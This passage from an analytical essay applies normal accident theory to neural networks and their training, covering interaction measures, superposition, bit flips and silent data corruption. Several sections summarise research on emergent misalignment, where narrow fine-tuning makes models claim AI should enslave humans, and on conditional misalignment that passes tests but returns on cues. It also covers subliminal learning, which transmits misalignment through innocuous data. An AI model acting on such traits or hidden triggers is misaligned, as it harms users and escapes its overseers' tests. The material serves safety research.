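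In Perrow's scheme this was a component failure accident, since a single structure failed from a known cause, metal fatigue. Perrow thought sufficiently careful organisations could in principle prevent such accidents. Downer disagrees, because no test can reproduce every condition an aircraft will meet, so engineers have to judge which conditions matter, and a sensible judgement can be wrong. He defines an *epistemic accident* as one that occurs because a technological assumption proves false, even though people had good reasons to hold it at the time.

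Like a system accident, an epistemic accident is impossible to foresee, but Downer thinks it is most likely in innovative systems, whether or not they are complex. A panel made from a new composite material has few interacting parts, yet engineers lack the decades of experience they have with aluminium. An epistemic accident is also likely to recur. If Flight 243 had vanished into the sea, other 737s of similar age would probably have failed in the same way, just as two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months in 1954. Finally, engineers learn something new from an epistemic accident. They learned nothing new about valves from the stuck one at Three Mile Island, but after Flight 243 the industry changed how it thinks about fatigue and inspects ageing aircraft.

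Downer acknowledges that Perrow discussed processes engineers do not understand, such as chemical reactions. But in those cases people know that they don't understand the process. Downer is concerned with systems that engineers have good reason to think they understand.

Downer's contrasts are too neat in places. The central sequence of the Three Mile Island accident had already occurred at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier, though he writes that the accident would be unlikely to recur even if thousands of identical reactors ran for a thousand years. It is also disputable whether Flight 243 fits his definition. The official investigators criticised the airline's maintenance, while the airline insisted it had met every requirement. Downer replies that his argument doesn't depend on this example, because if even the best engineering knowledge contains uncertainties, some of them will eventually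 cause accidents. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish how often such accidents happen, and "good reasons" are easy to dispute after a disaster.

### What kind of accident is a network's mistake?

Networks often fail on inputs unlike those in their training data. Suppose a hospital uses a network to find fractures in X-rays. It buys a new scanner, nobody tests the network on the new images, and the network misses a fracture. The missed fracture is an avoidable component failure accident, because developers have known for years that networks can do worse on images from unfamiliar machines.

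Suppose the hospital did test the network on thousands of images from the new scanner, with excellent results. The scanner's detector changes slightly as it ages, but every expert had good evidence that the change was too small to matter. Two years later, the change causes the network to begin missing fractures. This is an epistemic accident, because it resulted from a false but well-supported belief rather than from carelessness or a broken part.

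A system accident requires something else to fail as well. Suppose a separate program normally sends unusual images to a radiologist, but a software update has stopped it from working. The screen shows no images waiting, so the staff assume there are no difficult cases. The network then makes a mistake on an unusual image, and the radiologist would have caught that mistake. If nobody had anticipated this combination of failures, the accident fits Perrow's definition.

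The network is equally opaque in all three versions. The classification depends on what people had good reason to believe and on what else went wrong.

Downer's category fits networks well in some respects. They are new, and their mistakes recur across copies, because every hospital that runs the same weights on the same kind of image will get the same errors. It is less certain that people learn from the mistakes. The bracket experiment taught researchers something that also applied to other networks. But developers can often repair a network by adding the failed examples to its training data, an option airlines did not have with the 737, and this may remove the symptom without anyone discovering the cause.

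A more serious difficulty is that an epistemic accident requires a well-founded belief, and people who use an opaque network often lack one. If they know only that it did well on a test, they have little reason to trust it on very different inputs. Many failures on unfamiliar inputs are therefore ordinary component failures, and most of the rest are probably epistemic accidents. Neither kind requires faults to interact, so the opacity of networks supports Downer's theory better than Perrow's.

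### Why opacity still matters

Opacity can nevertheless contribute to a system accident by using up time. Let $t_n$ be the time people need to notice that something is wrong, $t_d$ the time to diagnose it, $t_a$ the time to act, and $t_s$ the time before the trouble spreads to the next part of the system. People can step in only if

$$t_n + t_d + t_a < t_s$$

Tight coupling reduces $t_s$, and opacity increases $t_n$ and $t_d$. An opaque system may have no more interactions between faults than a transparent one, but each interaction can do harm for longer. This claim is weaker than the second premise and easier to defend. It also fits Perrow's description of complex interactions as either invisible or "not immediately comprehensible".

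At Three Mile Island, diagnosis took most of the time, and closing the backup valve was easy once someone understood that it needed closing. Perrow credits the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with preventing the whole core from melting.

The low success rate of Anthropic's auditors suggests that diagnosing a network can take a long time too, although the auditors were looking for a motive that researchers had hidden. Interpretability tools may also stop working without warning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that engineers add to those inside a network to change its behaviour. If the vector loses its effect on new kinds of input, no error message appears.

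But people don't always need a diagnosis before they act. If they can switch the network off and use something else, $t_d$ drops out of the sum. The operators at Three Mile Island could not do that with a hot core. The hospital can send all its X-rays to a radiologist while engineers look for the fault. There is no such easy alternative when a car is steering itself past a lorry.

Even with a good fallback, someone has to notice the problem first. Creel points out that scientists often have no other way to check a computation's result, which is one reason they want to see how the program reached it. In the hospital, a report that misses a fracture looks the same as a correct report on a healthy bone, and the staff may suspect nothing until patients come back still in pain.

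## Interactive complexity: do a network's parts interact in unplanned ways?

The second premise of the five-step argument needs evidence that faults in a network, or in its training, combine in ways nobody planned. Some could come from how the parts are connected, which Perrow described in a list of eight traits. The rest has to come from experiments in which researchers introduce a fault and see what else changes.

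### Perrow's eight traits

*Accidents, Normal* pairs each trait of a complex system with the opposite trait of a linear system. The last two columns below apply these traits to a network and to its training.

| Complex system | Linear system | The network | The training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Spatial segregation | No clear meaning | Hardware only |
| Common-mode connections | Dedicated connections | Fits | Fits |
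| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | Fits | Fits |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | Fits in part | Mostly fails |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | Fails within a forward pass | Fits |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls | Mostly fails | Fits |
| Indirect information | Direct information | Fits in part | Fits |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | Fits | Fits |

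*Proximity* means that parts affect each other because they happen to be close together. Perrow's example in *Normal Accidents* is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi and was gashed beside the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo tank and the engine room. Two weights stored side by side in a computer's memory do not affect each other in this way, because each affects only the calculations that use it. However, the machines used for training share rooms, power and cooling, as in any data centre.

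*Common-mode connections* fit neural networks much better. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the first stage disturbs both. In a network, the same weights may help both to translate French and to add numbers. A single loss and usually a single schedule of step sizes govern everything the network learns in training, so a mistake in either can damage many skills at once.

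Deep neural networks closely fit the trait of *interconnected subsystems*. Every number in one layer can affect every number in the next, and every training example changes weights that other examples also change. But the trait only applies to a system with subsystems, and in a network it is often hard to say where one ends and another begins.

*Substitution* is difficult inside a network because engineers can't replace a faulty layer with one from another network, whose weights were trained to work with different layers. But networks often learn several copies of the same function, so damage to one copy may have little effect. During training, engineers can also return to a saved copy of the weights and replace the data, which is easier than replacing almost anything in a nuclear plant.

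A standard language model has no *feedback loop* within a forward pass, because the numbers move only from earlier layers to later ones. During text generation, a loop appears only when the software feeds each chosen token back into the model. Training is also a loop, because each change to the weights affects the next one. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs, a change in its behaviour also changes the data it learns from next.

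A finished network has few *controls*, mainly its instructions and a setting for how randomly the software picks tokens. Training has many more, such as the step size and the mixture of data, and the best value of one often depends on the others. Engineers get indirect *information* during training. They watch the loss and some test scores, which may look normal while an unwanted behaviour develops. In a finished network they can read every number, but have to infer what it represents. They have a *limited understanding* of both training and the finished network, for the reasons given in the previous section.

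The training process therefore has most of Perrow's traits and the network has fewer. Perrow gave no rule for how many traits make a system complex, so this comparison cannot settle whether either one is. He did warn that a complex system need not have "highly sophisticated technology, numerous components, or many stages of production", and that a complicated process can be linear, as building F-16 fighter planes is.

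Using the number of weights to measure a network's interactive complexity is the same shortcut. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of weights between layers, but the wider network could have fewer unplanned interactions if the extra width lets it keep unrelated functions separate.

### Measuring an interaction

An interaction between two faults has a simple measure. Let $h$ be the amount of harm, measured with neither fault, with each fault alone and with both. Then

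$$I = h(A,B) - h(A) - h(B) + h(\text{none})$$

Suppose a system does no harm when it works properly. Fault A alone does 1 unit of harm, fault B alone does 2, and both together do 50. Then

$$I = 50 - 1 - 2 + 0 = 47$$

If the harms had just added up, the two faults would have done 3 units of harm, so the other 47 come from the interaction. An $I$ of zero means the faults do not interact on this measure, and a negative $I$ means they do less harm together than the sum of their separate harms.

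A large $I$ does not by itself make something a system accident, because the formula doesn't measure whether anyone anticipated the interaction. A car with two brake circuits can stop if either one fails, but not if both do. This interaction is large, but the engineers had it in mind when they fitted the second circuit.

The result also depends on the scale. Suppose a model scores 90 on a test and two faults, each on its own, lower that score by 60 points. Together they cannot lower it by 120, because the score cannot fall below zero, so $I$ is at most $90 - 60 - 60 = -30$ even if the combination ruins the model. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) uses the same measure with the sign reversed to compare the effects of non-native English and typing errors on language models. It treats the number as descriptive only, because test scores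 have limits.

The problem of too many combinations is far worse in a neural network than with the valves at Three Mile Island. A billion weights form about $5 \times 10^{17}$ pairs, and damaging each pair in turn would take about 16,000 years at a million tests a second. Researchers have to test a sample of pairs or know where to look.

One way to know where to look would be to measure complexity from a system's design. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, tried this for a US laboratory that studies mining injuries. His test case was a program that controls office lights using five sensors. He drew the program's requirements as a graph, with a dot for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable depends on another, and proposed 15 metrics of the graph to represent three of Perrow's attributes. The number of arrows leaving a dot,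 for example, stood for common-mode connections. *Cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a graph, stood for interconnection. For a graph with one start and one end it is

$$V = E - N + 2$$

where $E$ is the number of arrows and $N$ the number of dots. Four dots in a row, joined by three arrows, give $V = 1$.

Thirty-two volunteers, most of them in technical jobs, used a more complex and a simpler version of the program and rated how predictable, observable and usable each was. Sammarco discarded four people's data because their long strings of top marks contradicted the observers' notes. In the first of three scenarios, the median predictability score was 2.42 out of 5 for the more complex version and 4.38 for the simpler one. Five of the 15 metrics correlated with the volunteers' ratings, with coefficients from 0.27 to 0.54.

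This is useful evidence that people find systems with some of Perrow's traits confusing, but it doesn't show whether those systems have more accidents. Sammarco acknowledges that nobody knew whether the five metrics would work for any other system. He also describes a study by Wolf, which found that complex, tightly coupled oil refineries had more fires, explosions and accidental releases. However, Wolf's index of complexity applied only to refineries.

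Sammarco's metrics transfer badly to neural networks because they count connections and ignore the weights on them. If 1,000 numbers in a layer each feed 1,000 others, the graph has 1,002,000 arrows and 2,002 dots once we add a start and an end, so $V$ is exactly one million. $V$ is the same before training, when the network produces nonsense, as it is afterwards. The metrics might work better for the sparse networks described in the previous section, where training determines which connections remain. They might also suit a deployed system, where an arrow could show that one program uses another's output.

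### Superposition and edited facts

*Superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, is a specific reason to expect unplanned interactions inside a network. A layer of 1,000 neurons, the units that each compute one number, can represent more than 1,000 features by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons, called a *direction*. Each neuron then helps represent many features, which makes it a common-mode connection in Perrow's sense.

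The drawback is that some directions overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Networks can work despite this overlap because most features are absent from most inputs. But small overlaps can add up. Suppose features 1 and 2 each overlap with feature 3 by 0.4, and later layers respond as if feature 3 is present when its signal is above 0.5. A fault that wrongly activates only feature 1 or only feature 2 at full strength gives feature 3 a signal of 0.4, which has no effect. Both faults together produce a signal of 0.8, and the network behaves as if feature 3 were present. If that does one unit of harm, then $I = 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$.

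The numbers are invented, and the example shows only that such an interaction is possible. Training tends to remove overlaps that often cause errors, because they raise the loss. It has much less effect on combinations that almost never occur in the training data, which are the ones that matter for system accidents.

The same overlaps explain why it is hard to correct a single fact in a network. Suppose a company has a new chief executive and engineers want the model to give the new name. A common approach treats one table of weights $W$ as a store, in which a pattern $k$ for the company retrieves the output $Wk$, leading to the old name. The simplest edit that makes it retrieve a new output $v$ is

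$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, as intended. For any other pattern $q$, however, the output becomes

$$W'q = Wq + \frac{k \cdot q}{k \cdot k}\,(v - Wk)$$

The side effect depends on how much $q$ overlaps with $k$. With no overlap, the output for $q$ doesn't change. If the overlap is 0.1, perhaps because $q$ represents a rival company, the network's output for the rival shifts by a tenth of the correction. More careful methods minimize the edit's effect on common patterns, but some overlapping patterns will still be affected.

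An edit can also change too little. If the network stores related facts elsewhere, it may give the new name when asked who runs the company but the old one when asked who signed its annual report. Each edit is a small, deliberate change to a component that also has other uses. Whether the resulting errors grow or fade in later layers is a separate question.

### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known experiment on unplanned side effects, extending a result the team first reported in 2025. The team *fine-tuned* OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw.

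The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans or offering unrequested illegal advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. On eight selected questions, 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate depends heavily on the questions. It was 6 per cent on the original study's wider set of 48, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

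Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a lesson on security. This suggests the model was learning something about the intentions behind the code as well as the code itself.

Betley and colleagues also tested whether stopping the training early could keep the insecure coding without the broader misalignment. They fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and examined it every ten steps. After about 40 steps, the models trained on insecure code began to differ from the others in the probability they assigned to misaligned answers. By then they already differed in the code they wrote, and both differences kept growing. Stopping early was therefore not a simple way to separate the two behaviours.

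Misaligned answers also became more common when the researchers asked for answers in the format of Python code, which resembled the training data. This happened even in models that had seemed unaffected when questioned normally, so a tester who questioned them only that way could have missed the problem.

The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50 per cent in the more recent GPT-4.1. Other researchers found that it increased with size in most model families they tested. Size may therefore matter in this case, but the evidence comes from measured behaviour rather than the number of weights.

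Emergent misalignment shows that two behaviours can be connected without anyone planning it, and it surprised researchers. But there was only one fault, the bad dataset. Its 6,000 examples are better counted as one failure than as 6,000, because they all came from the same decision and pushed the model the same way. A similar mistake at a company would therefore be a component failure accident. It might once have met Perrow's looser 1981 definition of a normal accident, which allowed a single failure, but that would be hard to argue now that the effect is well known.

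### A few features behind a broad effect

Emergent misalignment may also have a fairly simple cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) searched for it inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the model's internal numbers into features, to identify 2.1 million features. They compared how active the features were before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and selected 1,000 that had become more active. They then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misaligned answers.

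Ten features had the strongest effect. The most important, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, along with that character's other habits.

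The damage was also easy to reduce. About 120 examples of secure code brought the misalignment caused by insecure code down to 0.1 per cent. A similar amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to programming, brought it down to 0.5 per cent. The toxic persona feature could serve as an early warning, because it became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad and the tests still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad data reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

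These results are evidence against calling the network interactively complex. Perrow would have had little reason to call an interaction in a chemical plant incomprehensible if operators could detect the trouble with one gauge and correct it with one valve.

Nadaf's experiments on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct suggest that the connection exists before the fault. Nadaf had the untouched model read the same replies twice, once with the speaker described beforehand as reckless and once as careful. The differences in the model's internal numbers between the two readings gave a small set of directions for each of four subject areas. These sets overlapped by 51 per cent on average, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for random ones. Blocking the directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5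 per cent. Adding the directions to the untouched model caused up to 45.4 per cent of its answers to be misaligned.

So engineers could, in principle, look for such connections before anything goes wrong. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model's internal numbers before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

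The repairs are incomplete. When Nadaf blocked the directions during training, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Blocking them after training removed only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried to edit the directions out of a fine-tuned model's weights, but adding them back in brought back the misaligned behaviour as easily as in an unedited model. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, complicates the explanation by reporting that some other features become less active in misaligned models and that restoring certain ones improves the models' behaviour.

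Wang and colleagues acknowledged that theirs was an easy case. They already knew which behaviour to look for, a grading program could detect it easily, and the fine-tuning had been brief. The repair did not fully return some kinds of misbehaviour to normal levels.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises a more serious problem. Mixing benign examples into the training data, or adding them afterwards, can make a model pass the usual tests but still misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the bad data. Suppose a company repairs a model this way, and a customer later uses it with a template that happens to resemble the bad data. The model could then cause harm that neither the incomplete repair nor the template would visibly cause alone. This is closer to Perrow's idea than the original experiment is, because different people created the two conditions, and few would have thought to test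 for the pattern before the paper described it.

### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, an inspector could have found the flaws in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, studied a case with no visible flaws to find. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing anything that was not a plain list of numbers, they trained a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the results. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. They called this effect *subliminal learning*.

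Misalignment spread in the same way. The researchers made a teacher model, GPT-4.1, misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it produce lists of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on the rest. Almost 10 per cent of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent when the teacher was aligned. A student trained instead on the misaligned teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time.

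The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student were different models, but it did occur between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. Hidden references to owls would not explain this pattern, because a different model should be able to learn from them too. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains it. The reasoning is short for a student that learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

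Let both models start from the same weights, and let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For a given input, let $J$ be the table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

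where $\eta$ again sets the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Unless the square is zero, the student moves at least slightly towards the teacher's weights, and so towards the teacher's trait. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same outputs then correspond to different changes inside each model. The theorem covers one small step and does not establish how strong the effect will be after a full training run.

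In practice the effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it results from *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning shortcut that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The addition's capacity depends on a setting called the *rank*. In the open models they studied, a preference for cats passed to the student most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect weakened at much lower or higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

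Calling the whole phenomenon an artifact is probably too strong. OpenAI does not publish how it fine-tunes the models that showed some of the clearest effects. The theorem does not depend on LoRA, and Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier. This student model learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating its teacher's unrelated outputs on random images, without seeing a digit in training. For large language models, however, Nief and colleagues give good reason to doubt that traits spread reliably through any data one model produces for another.

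Fragility matters to Perrow's question because an effect that needs a specific combination of settings will occur less often, but people are also more likely to miss it when they test under slightly different settings.

### Experiments that combine conditions

Most of these studies introduce a single fault, such as one bad dataset or one teacher with an odd preference. They show that a network has hidden connections, but far fewer test whether two faults do more harm together.

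Nief and colleagues varied two conditions at once, although neither was a fault. One was whether the student saw Qwen's standard system prompt, a short instruction telling the model what it is, during training. The other was whether it saw the same prompt during testing. All the students learned from a teacher that loved wolves. At rank 32, they mentioned wolves in the following percentages of answers:

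| | Tested with the prompt | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with the prompt** | 50.4 | 12.9 |
| **Trained without it** | 2.3 | 16.0 |

Treating mentions of wolves as the harm and each use of the prompt as a condition gives

$$I = 50.4 - 12.9 - 2.3 + 16.0 = 51.2$$

percentage points. At rank 2 the same calculation gives only 1.1, so the interaction itself depends on a third setting. This is a clear, measured example of the interacting controls on Perrow's list. A tester who left out the prompt would have seen 12.9 per cent, not far above the untrained model's 8.9. But the teacher's data was the only thing wrong, and using the same prompt in training and testing is ordinary practice.

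Nadaf came closer to combining faults by fine-tuning a model on bad data from four subject areas at once. This raised the log-probability the model gave to misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 128.2 nats (a unit of log-probability). Training the model on each subject separately and adding the four sets of weight changes together raised it by 115.6 nats, so learning the subjects together had an extra effect of about 12.6 nats.

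The extra effect is small and depends on the method. Harmless data from four subjects raised the measure by 115.2 nats, so most of the increase did not come from bad advice. On another measure, which also accounts for changes in the probability of well-behaved answers, training on everything together scored 9.2 nats below the comparison. When a second model judged the answers, the mixture produced more misaligned ones than the average single subject, 26.9 per cent against 15.4, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Results for pairs of subjects were also inconsistent. Bad financial and sports advice had an extra effect together, while two pairs that included insecure code had none.

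The simple formula gives a quite different result from Nadaf's comparison. Three of the four subjects each raised the measure by more than 115.6 nats on their own, so their separate effects add up to more than 346. The mixture produced barely a third of that, which makes the interaction strongly negative. Bad data from one subject was enough to cause most of the damage, and adding bad data from the others increased it only a little. This is the opposite of Perrow's pattern, in which each failure is minor until it combines with another.

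Small changes can also do harm by accumulating. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), fine-tuning on a small number of harmless examples can undo a model's safety training, because the weights drift step by step in a dangerous direction. The paper proposes scoring each example's risk by how much it adds to the drift, and the scores worked well across several models. Such scores would work poorly if the danger lay mainly in particular combinations of examples, so in this case, at least, engineers can find much of the risk by checking examples one at a time.

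## How small faults grow or die out inside a network

Perrow wrote that small failures propagate through transformation processes. The hidden connections inside a network let a fault spread, but they don't determine whether it grows or shrinks along the way. A language model passes its numbers through dozens of layers and repeats the calculation for every token, so even a slight tendency to enlarge errors could matter a great deal.

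### Random networks

The clearest mathematics concerns networks that nobody has trained yet. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied very wide networks with random weights. Suppose such a network receives two inputs that differ slightly, as if a small fault had altered one of them. On average, each layer multiplies the squared distance between the two signals by

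$$\chi = \sigma_w^2 \; \mathbb{E}\left[f'(h)^2\right]$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ sets the spread of the weights, with each weight in a layer of $N$ inputs having variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. The term $f'(h)$ is the slope of the layer's fixed function at the number $h$ it receives, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the layer. Large weights increase the difference between the signals, and flat stretches of $f$ reduce it.

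If $\chi$ is 1.1, a hundred layers multiply the squared distance by $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, and the distance itself by about 117. If $\chi$ is 0.9, the squared distance shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original value, and the distance to about half of one per cent. The equivalent of the growth rate $\lambda$ used earlier for the double pendulum is $\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\ln\chi$ per layer. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) uses this rate to locate the boundary between growth and decay. The formula holds only while the difference is small. In the networks Poole and colleagues simulated, growing differences eventually levelled off.

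Networks far from that boundary are hard to train. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same $\chi$ governs the corrections that travel backwards through the layers during training. If $\chi$ is well below 1, the early layers receive almost no information about how to change, and if it is well above 1, the corrections explode. At $\chi = 0.9$, a difference between inputs fades over a scale of $1/|\ln 0.9|$, or about 9.5 layers, and in the paper's experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, a network learned only if its depth was not much greater than that scale. Engineers must therefore start a very deep network of this kind near $\chi = 1$ for it to learn at all, which also rules out the most extreme growth of errors at the start of training.

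### What training changes

Modern language models differ from these random networks in their design as well as their weights. Their layers have *residual connections*, which means that each layer computes an update and adds it to its input:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + g_l(x_l)$$

A fault in $x_l$ therefore passes to the next layer in full unless the update $g_l$ cancels it. The models also use *normalisation*, which rescales the numbers to a standard size before a layer uses them, so a fault matters only in proportion to the rest of the signal. Suppose a fault has size 1 in a signal of size 10. If later updates raise the signal to 100 and leave the fault unchanged, its share falls from a tenth to a hundredth. If the fault is huge, the rescaling shrinks the rest of the signal instead.

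Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured how training changes the sensitivity of layers in the Pythia models, a family of small language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. For each layer, Farid estimated how much it stretches a small change in the direction it stretches most. In the 12-layer model, a layer stretched such a change about 1.8 times as much as the signal itself at the start of training and almost 9 times as much by the end, so training had made the individual layers much more sensitive.

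The network as a whole became only moderately more sensitive, because the direction one layer stretches most is usually not the direction the next layer stretches most. If these directions had lined up across all twelve layers, the worst change would have been multiplied by tens of trillions. Farid's measurements imply a factor of about 1,000, up from about 220 before training. These factors describe worst cases, so they can't be compared with $\chi$, which averages over random directions. The measurements also come from only two small models and eight short prompts. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports several signs of chaos in the internal dynamics of language models, but two internal states can drift apart without either leading to a bad answer.

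### Flipped bits

Radiation or an ageing chip can flip a *bit*, one of the binary digits in a stored number. The harm depends largely on which digit flips. In the common 16-bit format float16, the number 0.01 is stored as roughly $1.28 \times 2^{-7}$. Flipping the last digit of the fraction changes the number by less than 0.1%, while flipping the top digit of the exponent multiplies it by $2^{16}$, to about 655.

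Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped one bit at a time in three open models of 4 to 9 billion weights while the models worked on 13 tasks. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points on any task. Without faults, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini answered 84 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Its score fell to 62.8 per cent when the flips hit the top exponent bit, but stayed above 80 per cent when they hit any other position.

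The effect of a fault also depended on where and when it occurred. On a science test, faults in the first 29 of Phi's 32 layers left its accuracy between 81.3 and 82.2 per cent, while faults in the last three left it just above 80 per cent. Huang and colleagues think later layers partly correct earlier errors, so errors in the last few layers go largely uncorrected. They also found that calculations tend to dilute an error when they expand a list of numbers and concentrate it when they compress the list.

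A few spots were much weaker. Models store information about earlier tokens to avoid recomputing it. Faults in one layer's part of this store cut Phi's accuracy to 73.3 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for faults in the previous layer's part. In one arithmetic problem, faults at most of the tested steps of the answer were almost harmless, but faults at two of them lowered accuracy by up to ten points. *Mixture-of-experts* models use only some of their weights for each token, and a router selects which ones. A single error in the router can do severe damage, though the router holds less than a thousandth of the weights.

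Memory with error correction can often repair a single flip, so Huang and colleagues also tried two flips in the same weight. This allows a rare direct use of the interaction formula from the previous section. Phi's average score over the 13 tasks was 65.54 without faults, 63.97 with one flip and 61.92 with two. The losses are 1.57 and 3.62 points, so

$$I = 3.62 - 1.57 - 1.57 = 0.48$$

Two flips together therefore did slightly more harm than two separate flips would have. But both hit the same stored number, so the result is better evidence about how computers store numbers than about how distant parts of a network affect each other. Huang and colleagues did not test flips in two different weights. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026), which simulates many flips across a model's weights, warns of incoherent text, drifting meaning and sudden failure.

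### Hardware faults during training

When a network is in use, a wrong number in a single calculation usually does no harm after the answer is finished, but during training it can become part of the weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes how this happens. A chip returns a wrong result without any error message, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. The program uses the result as if it were valid, and the error passes into the corrections and then into the weights.

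Silent data corruption is not rare in large training runs. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Meta's report that it interrupted Llama 3 training six times in 54 days, and Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two while training Gemini. To study its effects, they ran the same training on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests.

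On some of the faulty machines, individual results were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. But when the researchers restored the correct weights after every step, the total error in a step's correction never exceeded about 5 per cent of the correction's size. Over longer runs without this reset, the loss stayed close to normal while the weights drifted towards a different solution. When the researchers fine-tuned finished models, most of the faulty machines produced models about as good as the healthy machine's, but on some the loss suddenly jumped, and in a few cases this ruined the model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) found a similar pattern for permanent chip faults, where training often looked normal but occasionally diverged.

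A simple model of gradient descent shows how the same process can do both. Let $e$ be the distance of a weight from its best value and $c$ the curvature of the loss there, meaning how steeply the loss rises on either side. One step changes the distance to

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - \eta c)\, e_t$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta c$ is 0.5, every step halves the error, and the weight soon recovers from a fault. If $\eta c$ is 2.1, every step overshoots and leaves the weight 10 per cent further away on the other side.

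Training can run close to the limit of 2. Farid trained a small one-layer language model at 56 step sizes from each of three random starting points. In the runs that trained successfully, $\eta c$ in the steepest direction was typically about 2.14, slightly above the limit. These runs didn't diverge, because the curvature changes as the weights move, and large swings tend to move the weights to where it is lower. In a simpler example with two weights, the loss jumped tenfold within two steps and then settled by itself. Nobody has established whether the jumps in large training runs work this way.

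Engineers can intervene instead of waiting for the weights to recover. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that recomputing the latest step as soon as a detector flagged it largely prevented the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. When the loss jumped during PaLM's training, Google's engineers returned to an earlier copy of the model and skipped some data. Both remedies require a visible sign of trouble, which may be missing when the weights drift slowly and the loss looks normal.

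### The super weight

The most striking evidence that a network can be sensitive to a small fault comes from *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers set one of the about seven billion weights in Meta's Llama-7B to zero, and the model produced gibberish. For comparison, they removed 7,000 other weights, the largest in the model. *Perplexity* in the table measures how badly a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it would be choosing among.

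| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on tests (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1 | 5.7 |
| 7,000 largest other weights removed | 69.2 | 6.1 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1 | 1,211 |

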